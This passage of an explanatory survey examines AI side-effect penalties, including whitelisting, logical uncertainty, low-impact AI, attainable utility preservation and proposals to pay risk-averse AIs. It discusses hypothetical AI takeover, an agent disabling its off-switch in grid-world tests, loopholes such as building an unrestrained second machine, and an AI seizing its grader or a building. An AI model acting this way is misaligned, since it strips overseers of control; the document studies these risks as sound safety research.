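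The operators would still have to understand the questions and answer them honestly and well. An agent that benefits from permission may try to influence the people who grant it. Turner therefore wanted an agent that could propose additions to its whitelist while being indifferent to whether people approved them, but he gave no method for building one.

### What became of whitelisting

Turner soon changed his approach, writing in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (September 2018) that "Impact isn't about object identities" or particle positions. He proposed measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied that idea to larger simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's later measure and replaces its fixed penalty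 weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs.

The idea of limiting an agent to permitted changes persists mainly in the work on querying. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) cites Zhang, Durfee and Singh for constraints on an agent's actions, which it lists as one of several approaches to the problem, along with redesigning rewards and penalizing departures from a baseline.

The problem now arises in agents built on language models, which can send messages and edit files. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most work on side effects in such agents has tested them for harmful behaviour instead of training them to avoid it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried a penalty on agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. In cases designed as traps, the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The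 agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of favours instead of 77.5. The experiment suggests that a penalty can work when designers know whose interests are at risk, but it didn't test a penalty for changing the world in general.

Turner has since added a disclaimer to the original post, saying that he had treated reward functions as though they specified an agent's goals, which he now regards as a serious misconception. The same note appears above his post on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. He now compares a reward to a setting that determines how strongly each example changes the system during training. On this view, an AI trained with a penalty for broken vases may become careful around vases without wanting to keep the penalty low.

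An agent that explicitly calculates a score for every plan will give distant stars more weight than the vase if its formula includes them. An AI that has only learned habits from rewards need not calculate such a score, and the stars would have affected its training only if the designer's measurements had included them. It is therefore less likely to take drastic action to prevent supernovae, but its designer also has less reason to assume that it will avoid breaking a vase in a room unlike those it trained in.

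## Logical uncertainty about distant effects

A robot whose penalty includes effects on distant stars might still protect the vase if it had no idea which of its plans would disturb the stars more. When Turner proposed whitelisting, he suggested that logical uncertainty might leave the robot this uncertain.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things we already know, because we have not done the computation or cannot do it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we have not seen. If the output depends on a coin toss that we missed, we cannot work it out by thinking and have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, we are unsure only because we have not done the arithmetic.

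Chaotic systems are also hard to predict because tiny differences in their starting conditions grow rapidly. If a forecaster's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gives her only about ten more days of useful forecasts. A faster computer gives her none, because it would start from the same imprecise measurements. If she knew the starting conditions and the laws exactly, and the laws were deterministic, her only remaining uncertainty would be logical.

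| Source of uncertainty | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A coin toss nobody saw | Looking |
| Chaotic dynamics | The weather a year from now | More precise measurement, but only for a short time |
| Undone computation | A distant digit of pi | More computing |

A robot trying to predict how its movements will affect other galaxies does not know where the atoms there are. Small errors about their positions may grow, and even with perfect data the robot could not calculate the motion of so many atoms.

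### Probabilities for unproved statements

Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

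Garrabrant and colleagues' method, logical induction, gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises it over time. They treat the probabilities as prices in a stock market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The prices meet their criterion if, roughly, no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

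Suppose the market charged 20 cents for a share in "this digit of pi is a 7", for one distant digit after another. A trader who sold a share in each would have to pay out $1 about one time in ten, so she would make an average of 10 cents a share for as long as the market kept that price. If no quick method predicts the digits, the price must settle near 10 cents to end her profits. The reasoner therefore learns to give each such statement a probability of about 10 per cent long before it can calculate the digit.

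*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would merely estimate whether a statement is provable. Logical induction also checks traders' holdings against every consistent way of assigning truth and falsehood to the statements they bet on, so it can give sensible probabilities even to statements that nobody can prove or disprove.

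Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power, it does not make decisions, and its good behaviour may take an extremely long time to appear. The algorithm also learns how often a digit is a 7 by eventually seeing many of the digits calculated, whereas an agent may never find out how its earlier plans affected distant galaxies. Logical induction therefore shows that a reasoner can have sensible expectations about things it has not computed, but not that an agent would expect the same distant impact from every plan.

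### Turner's suggestion as a formula

Turner discussed this idea in only one sentence, where he hoped that most reasonable plans would incur roughly the same level of "interstellar penalty noise". The formula and tests below are not in his post, and their numbers are only illustrations.

Suppose the agent chooses the plan a with the highest value of:

R(a) − k[n(a) + F(a)]

R is the reward, n is the impact nearby, F is the impact far away, and k is the weight on the penalty. The agent cannot calculate F, so it uses the expected value. If this is the same number c for every plan, the score becomes:

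R(a) − k × n(a) − kc

The last term lowers every plan's score equally, so it does not affect how the plans rank. A broken vase then counts against a plan as much as it would if the distant stars did not exist.

The actual distant effects may still differ enormously from plan to plan, as long as the agent's expectations of them are the same. For example, two unknown digits of pi both have an expected value of 4.5, even if one turns out to be 0 and the other 9.

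Ignorance from missing data or chaos would protect the vase equally well. But logical uncertainty protects it even if the agent knows the laws of physics and the position of every atom, as long as the agent cannot work out the consequences.

### How equal the plans must be

Let F be about 10²² units, one for each star system within reach, and let a broken vase add one unit. The vase determines the choice between two otherwise equal plans only if their expected values of F differ by less than one unit, or one part in 10²². That precision is like knowing the distance to the nearest star to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Plans that matched to within a billionth of a per cent could still differ by 10¹¹ units, far outweighing the vase.

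Symmetry could make the expectations match exactly. If the robot can carry the box in its left or right hand and knows nothing that links either hand to more disturbance among the stars, it should expect the same F from both. But even a slight known difference, such as the extra time the robot needs to walk round the vase, breaks this equality.

A defender of Turner could reply that chaos evens out such differences. Once two weather systems have completely diverged, the size of the nudge that separated them no longer affects how different they are, so the distant disturbance might reach the same ceiling whatever the robot did. But a larger disturbance would reach it sooner. If disturbances doubled every year and the penalty covered a billion years, a plan that started with twice the disturbance would reach the ceiling a year earlier, which would add about one part in a billion to F, or 10¹³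 units.

The cancellation also works only when the agent ranks plans by a simple sum. A designer might instead forbid any plan with a total penalty above 1,000 units. With F at 10²², the robot could not pick up the box, because doing so would exceed that limit.

Equal expectations also don't help if the robot can avoid the whole penalty by doing nothing. As before, it will then move the box only if k is too small to protect the vase. The designer could compare each plan with a harmless action, such as lifting an arm, instead of with inaction. The distant effects would then cancel, but only for plans that have the same expected F as lifting an arm.

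Squaring the total penalty, to discourage large impacts more strongly, would cause the opposite problem. Breaking one vase would then add (F + 1)² − F², or about 2 × 10²² units, so the robot might not risk breaking it for almost any reward.

### If the agent can calculate more

An agent can reduce its logical uncertainty by thinking, so a more capable agent may lose the protection that uncertainty provides. Suppose that under any plan each star adds either 0 or 2 units to the penalty, and the agent considers both equally likely. Every plan then has an expected F of 10²². If the agent could calculate the outcome for only 100 of the stars, its estimates for two plans would typically differ by about ten units, enough to outweigh the vase. If it could calculate the outcome for all of them, the typical difference would be about 10¹¹ units.

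The agent would also have a reason to do these calculations. If it could find a plan with a penalty 10¹¹ units lower, it could do a great deal of damage nearby while building the computers for the search and still reduce its total penalty. Tests on a weaker agent would not reveal this problem, because that agent could not tell its plans apart.

Missing data and chaos might protect the vase for longer, because no amount of computing can reveal the position of an atom that the agent has never observed. But the agent could build better telescopes, and it would need to learn only a little about how its plans affect a few hundred stars.

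The agent can also predict some differences between plans without detailed calculation. If it builds a large power station, it can then do more of everything, including launching probes. This might increase its expected effect on distant stars, or reduce that effect if the agent used the energy to keep distant matter as close as possible to the baseline. Either way, the agent would have a reason to expect a different F with the power station than without it.

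Turner wrote only of "most reasonable plans", which might exclude power stations and probes. But an agent that searches for the highest score will look for exceptions. If one plan in a million has a noticeably lower expected F, the agent will choose it, even if the rest are nearly equal. The designer added the penalty to prevent unreasonable plans, so she cannot assume the agent will consider only reasonable ones.

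### The cancellation argument in ethics

Philosophers have used similar reasoning to defend consequentialism, the family of theories on which the consequences of our acts determine what we ought to do. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected that we have no idea what most of those consequences are. If he is right, consequentialism cannot guide us, because the unknown consequences may easily outweigh the known ones.

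In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly delays other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child they have. That child's whole life, and the lives of its descendants, are then among the consequences of helping.

Greaves thinks it is implausible that such effects fade, as some consequentialists have hoped, because each changed person goes on to change others. She also shows that the actual good and bad effects do not cancel out, by treating them as a random walk in which each step adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability. After 10,000 steps, the total is on average about 80 units from zero, and after a million steps it is about 800. As the number of effects grows, their total shrinks relative to that number but grows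 relative to the benefit to the old lady. We therefore have little more than a 50 per cent chance of being right about which act will turn out better.

However, the expected effects may cancel even if the actual ones do not. Let E₁ and E₂ be two possible distant outcomes with values V₁ and V₂. Let p be the probability that helping leads to E₁ and walking on leads to E₂, and let q be the probability that they lead to the opposite outcomes. This adds to the expected value of helping, compared with walking on:

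(p − q)(V₁ − V₂)

If p equals q, the result is zero, no matter how much the outcomes differ in value. Greaves argues that p and q are equal in cases like this one. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which the dictator arises because nobody helped her. The foreseeable benefit to the old lady then determines which choice is better.

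As in Turner's case, p and q have to be almost exactly equal. If one outcome is better than the other by a billion lives, a difference of one in a billion between p and q changes the expected value by one life.

Greaves's reply relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that our evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects this principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. For example, if someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the covers, the probability of a red cover is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours.

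Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. If we know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, any credence in heads other than one half seems arbitrary. She adds that medical statisticians often treat the possibilities as equally likely before the evidence comes in, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have little reason to take a doctor's advice. She concedes that nobody has stated exactly when the principle holds. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), is more pessimistic about defending the principle, but concludes that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality as a whole, not just consequentialism.

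Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues from statistical theory that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we cannot trace each act's consequences. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, adds that whether we can track what matters is a separate question from what matters. On that view, Lenman could be right about our ignorance without showing that the unseen consequences are unimportant.

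### Reasons that do not mirror each other

Greaves calls the case of the old lady simple cluelessness, and she thinks it poses no threat to consequentialism. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, other reasons to think that they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

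Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. The usual estimates of its value count the young children it saves. But saving children also affects the size of the population, through the children they later have and through changes in how many children other families choose to have. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few, and the effects of a larger population might be bigger than the benefit to the children themselves. Outside funding might also lead governments to provide less health care.

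The case for thinking the world is overpopulated rests on different evidence from the case for thinking it is underpopulated, so we have no reason to expect the two cases to be equally strong. Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires a credence of exactly one half whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

She suggests representing this kind of doubt by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1 unit, and its population effects are worth either 10 or −10. If the evidence allows any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 that the population effects are good, their expected value lies anywhere from −4 to 4. The donation's total expected value is then between −3 and 5, so we cannot say whether it does good in expectation.

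Greaves considers several rules for choosing in such a case. A lenient rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so it would permit both donating and not donating. A strict rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any of those probabilities, so it would forbid both. She tentatively prefers a rule that makes it indeterminate which act is permissible, because this best explains why people find such choices so uncomfortable. But she observes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those choices without being paralysed. She therefore leaves open how serious the problem is.

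Lok Lam Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes. The distinction does seem hard to maintain. Even helping the old lady might have predictable tendencies, such as encouraging onlookers to help others or making a driver late for work. Once we notice one, helping and not helping are no longer perfectly symmetrical.

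### Consequences that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to consequences that we have not thought of or understand only vaguely. He says we should not assume that these affect every option equally, because the possibilities we have thought of may be a biased sample. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, cautious people may notice more dangers, and everyone is influenced by what they read and whom they talk to. We do not know the direction of the overall bias, but he argues that this is no reason to treat it as zero.

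He therefore gives each option a set of expected values, one for every reasonable way of filling in the details, and calls one option better only if its expected value is higher in every case. If neither option is better and their values differ in at least one case, he calls them incomparable.

Incomparable options behave differently from equal ones. If two options were exactly equal, adding a benefit of 0.1 to one would make it better. Adding 0.1 to the donation above changes its range from between −3 and 5 to between −2.9 and 5.1, which still does not tell us whether to donate. Likewise, if distant effects made an agent's options incomparable, the agent could not use a vase to decide between them.

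DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling AI systems that might have harmful goals. He guesses that the research could lower the chance that such systems disempower humanity and settle space by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one, for example by making AI companies complacent. He says he made up the numbers, and argues that we have no grounds for more precise ones. Greaves and MacAskill disagree. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

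The dispute depends on how wide the ranges should be, and neither side has a way to measure them. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that people may still be able to form a reasonable expectation about a difficult question if they investigate it carefully enough. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it leaves open what to do in the meantime. Another critic hopes for a theory of how people make sensible judgements about possibilities they have not considered, just as logical induction partly explains how they make such judgements about unproved mathematics. But logical induction assumes that the reasoner's language can already express every statement, so it would need a substantial extension to cover possibilities the reasoner cannot yet describe.

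### When equal ignorance justifies cancelling

Distant effects cancel in expectation if swapping two plans would leave everything the agent knows about those effects unchanged. The robot's choice between its left and right hands may meet this condition. Its choice between a short route and a long one does not, because it knows it will move for longer on the long one. The choice to build the power station does not meet it either, because the agent can think of reasons why building it would increase distant disturbance and different reasons why it would reduce it. The agent would be guessing if it treated those reasons as balanced, and with 10²² units at stake, that guess would determine what it does.

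A small asymmetry need not matter if the agent can show its expected effect is smaller than the nearby stakes. A donor choosing between two similar hospitals might reasonably conclude this if she thinks almost nothing she does could affect the far future, but not merely because she does not know which hospital is better for the far future.

Cancellation is harder to achieve in a side-effect penalty than in ethics, because the penalty counts every change against a plan, whether the change is good or bad for people. If one plan has 1,000 unpredictable distant effects and another has 2,000, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, then a consequentialist assigns both plans an expected distant value of zero. An agent penalized one unit for every change would instead expect penalties of 1,000 and 2,000. The designer could remove this difference by letting good changes offset bad ones, but she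 would then have to specify which changes are good.

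## Agents whose goals or penalties are limited to their surroundings

A designer could also keep distant events out of an agent's calculation from the start. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls one way of doing this domesticity. The designer limits the AI's goals, for example to answering questions while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. Bostrom reasons that it may be easier to specify how an AI should behave in one narrow situation than in the world at large.

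However, an AI with a small goal may still want a great deal of power. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make at least a million paperclips and has no use for more. It can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it keeps taking resources to reduce the chance that it has failed. Suppose its utility is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. With invented probabilities, its options might look like this:

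| What the agent does | Chance that it has failed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a million paperclips and stops | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Counts them again | 1 in a million | 0.999999 |
| Makes a billion more | 1 in a billion | 0.999999999 |
| Turns the planet into paperclips and sensors | 1 in a trillion | 0.999999999999 |

The cap makes each improvement smaller than the last, but every row is still better than the one above it. Taking the planet adds only about 10⁻⁹, and the agent takes it because it loses nothing by doing so. An agent that accepted any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success might stop earlier, but it might also pick the plan that uses the whole planet, which also meets that threshold.

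### Chosen variables and detectable differences

The agent would stop if it cared even slightly about something that expansion damages. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore combine a capped goal u with a penalty R for impact:

U = u − μR

where μ sets how much impact matters. If taking the planet counts as an impact of 1 and μ is 0.001, it costs the agent a million times what it gains. The cap on u prevents the agent from justifying a huge impact by a huge success.

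Whether distant events matter now depends on R. One option is to describe the world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Armstrong and Levinstein would use millions or billions of them, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. For each combination V of their values, the AI compares the probability of V if somebody switched it on with the probability if nobody did:

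R = the largest value of |P(V given on) − P(V given off)|

A distant supernova affects this penalty only if it changes the probability of something on the list. Effects the AI cannot foresee add nothing to it, because the probabilities are the AI's own forecasts. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, the breakfast might change who wins, but it counts as low impact because the AI could not have predicted that effect.

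The list of things used to describe the world has to be chosen carefully. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, considers describing the world by large objects such as mountains, planets and galaxies. If impact were then measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial.

The formula can also miss a large effect when there are many variables. Suppose there are 30, each equally likely to be high or low without the AI. There are about a billion possible combinations, each with a probability of about one in a billion. An AI that forced one variable to be high every time would double the probability of half the combinations and reduce the rest to zero, so R would be only about one in a billion. Adding up the changes across all the combinations would detect this effect, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula.

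Their other main option is to measure how hard the AI's influence is to detect. If nobody can now tell whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, they ask how large a random sample of data about the world, taken perhaps 50 years later, an ideal reasoner would need before the evidence favoured one answer by ten to one on whether the AI had been switched on. Needing less data means the AI had more impact. Their formula gives the amount of data, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty. If the data cover only places that light from the AI could have reached in 50 years, a supernova a million light years away does not count. A probe on its way to cause one would be within range, but it would be easy to miss in a small sample.

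Penalties like these also discourage large effects that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid. Each AI cares only about the case where the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI can give the right coordinate without expecting to have much impact.

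### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' measure from 2018, relative reachability, penalises an agent for putting possible states of the world out of its reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reach₀(s) − reach(s))

Here reach₀(s) is how easily the agent could get to state s from the baseline, and reach(s) is how easily it can get there now. In the simplest version, each is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot.

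Suppose the world contains only a vase and a distant star, and the agent can destroy either but repair neither. Breaking the vase makes two of the four possible states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and destroying the star carries the same penalty. Causing a supernova is therefore penalized as much as breaking the vase, however far away the star is. If the baseline is inaction, a supernova that would have happened anyway adds no penalty.

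Because the penalty is an average, it can never exceed 1, but distant losses can still make the added penalty for breaking the vase very small. If every plan destroyed ten distant objects, the penalty would already be 0.999, and breaking the vase would add only 0.0005. The designer can avoid this by describing states in terms of nearby things, but then the agent would receive no penalty for destroying a star.

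One of Krakovna and colleagues' tests shows why it helps to count states. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal, and the agent can push boxes but not pull them. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for being unable to return to the start is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the quicker one. With relative reachability, the agent takes the longer route, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable.

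### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's later measure, attainable utility preservation, concerns what the agent could achieve. In a simple version, the designer picks n other goals, often at random, and the penalty for an action is:

(1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do at goal i from then on. If building a power station would raise its best scores on three goals from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2. Gains count as well as losses, so this measure discourages Bostrom's paperclip maker from acquiring a planet's worth of power. Turner proposed using the impact of making a single paperclip as the unit, and giving the agent a fixed budget of such units.

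In Turner's original version, the other goals concern only the agent's own actions and observations over a limited period. A supernova whose light will not arrive in that period does not change the agent's scores on these goals, so it adds nothing to the penalty, even if the agent caused it. Building a rocket powerful enough to cause the supernova probably would add to the penalty, because the agent could use the rocket for many other things.

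Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli tested the measure in small grid worlds. In one, somebody was about to switch the agent off, and the agent could disable the switch. The agent left the switch alone because disabling it would have preserved the agent's ability to pursue every other goal, which counted as a large change from doing nothing. A penalty that counted only losses did not stop the agent from disabling it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With only one randomly generated extra goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects.

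None of these worlds resembled a universe with distant galaxies, so the experiments don't show how either measure would work in one. Armstrong also described a loophole in Turner's measure. The agent could build a second machine to pursue its goal without restraint, while keeping its own abilities roughly unchanged.

### Paying risk-averse AIs

Some recent proposals try to shape what an AI wants instead of penalising its impact. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AIs to care less about each extra dollar, or other resource, the more they already control. They consider an AI with goals its makers never intended and a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Suppose instead that its utility for w dollars is:

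u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Rebelling is then worth at most 0.5, since utility never exceeds 1. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is better when:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

About $394 is enough to deter the AI from rebelling, or roughly ten cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. The cap did not restrain the paperclip maker, but it works here because the AI would lose its pay if a rebellion failed. It stops working if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to pay earlier, weaker systems to reveal their real goals and help make later ones safe. They also warn against too much risk aversion, since an AI with a much lower cap might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

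This formula has the same shape as 1 − e^(−W/K), so an AI's choices do not depend on how rich it already is. This makes the right behaviour easier to reward in training. But the formula also has no lower bound, so an AI that applied it to human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

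How an AI spends its money can also make distant consequences matter again. An AI that cares about all the paperclips in the world may regard even a small purchase as a gamble, because its effects could spread unpredictably for centuries. Taking over might reduce that uncertainty, but Thornley and MacAskill calculate that slightly higher pay would outweigh this advantage. One critic also objected that a failed takeover attempt would alert people to the danger far more effectively than an AI's paid confession.

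### Whether AIs can learn to be risk-averse

Recent language models have mostly become less averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which the study classes as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 remained more cautious. The study used only even odds, so it does not show how these models would treat a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

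Developers can train a model only on small gambles, but its caution would matter most when it could seize vast resources. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution carries over from small stakes to large ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of cases with astronomical stakes. After learning from worked examples with small prizes, it did so in about 70 per cent. This is a large effect, given that the stakes were up to 98 orders of magnitude higher than in training, but caution that fails in about 30 per cent of cases is not a reliable safeguard.

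Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave as though they were always given a written description of a risk-averse character. When the format of the test changed, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. As side effects of the method, all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles close to the threshold.

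### Satisfying cheap preferences

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Alex Mallen proposes giving AIs what they already want when doing so takes few resources. If an AI mainly wants high scores from its grader, developers could award it the top score after every task unless they caught it undermining them. It would then have little to gain from seizing control of the grading. This works best for preferences about nearby things. Developers cannot easily satisfy an AI that cares about what happens far away or in the distant future, because they do not control those things.

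Mallen's trial shows how hard it is to find out what an AI wants. He offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In two attempts, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more basic objection in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone whose need for oxygen is easily met is still not easy to satisfy overall if they also want to improve the world without limit. Remote outcomes can dominate an AI's choices in the same way. Suppose its easily satisfied preferences are worth at most 1 in total, and it also values each star system it controls at 10⁻¹⁰. The 10²² systems within reach are then worth 10¹², so it would risk everything its developers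 give it for a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking them all.

Mallen recognises this danger and adds that meeting the AI's easily satisfied preferences could leave the ambitious one to determine its behaviour. He thinks the proposal is most promising for early systems that could not take over anyway, because an AI that no longer needed to pursue a high score might do more honest work on safety.

### Harm beyond the boundary

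An agent that gives no weight to anything outside a boundary, such as one whose whitelist exempts distant regions, has no reason of its own to avoid harm there. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a similar problem in one of their designs, which leaves the content of an AI's message out of the penalty so that the AI can give useful advice. They warn that the message can then be very dangerous.

Limiting what an agent cares about also does not limit where it acts. One commenter suggested giving AIs a preference for keeping a tungsten cube on a developer's desk, discounted by about 21 per cent a year so that half the value falls in the first three years. If each year is worth one unit before discounting, keeping the cube there for ever would be worth about 4.33 units. A 1 per cent chance each year of losing it for good would reduce that to 4.15. The AI could therefore gain up to 0.18 units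 by taking control of the building, or the city, to prevent that loss. Harm to the people there would count against the plan only if it made someone more likely to take the cube away.
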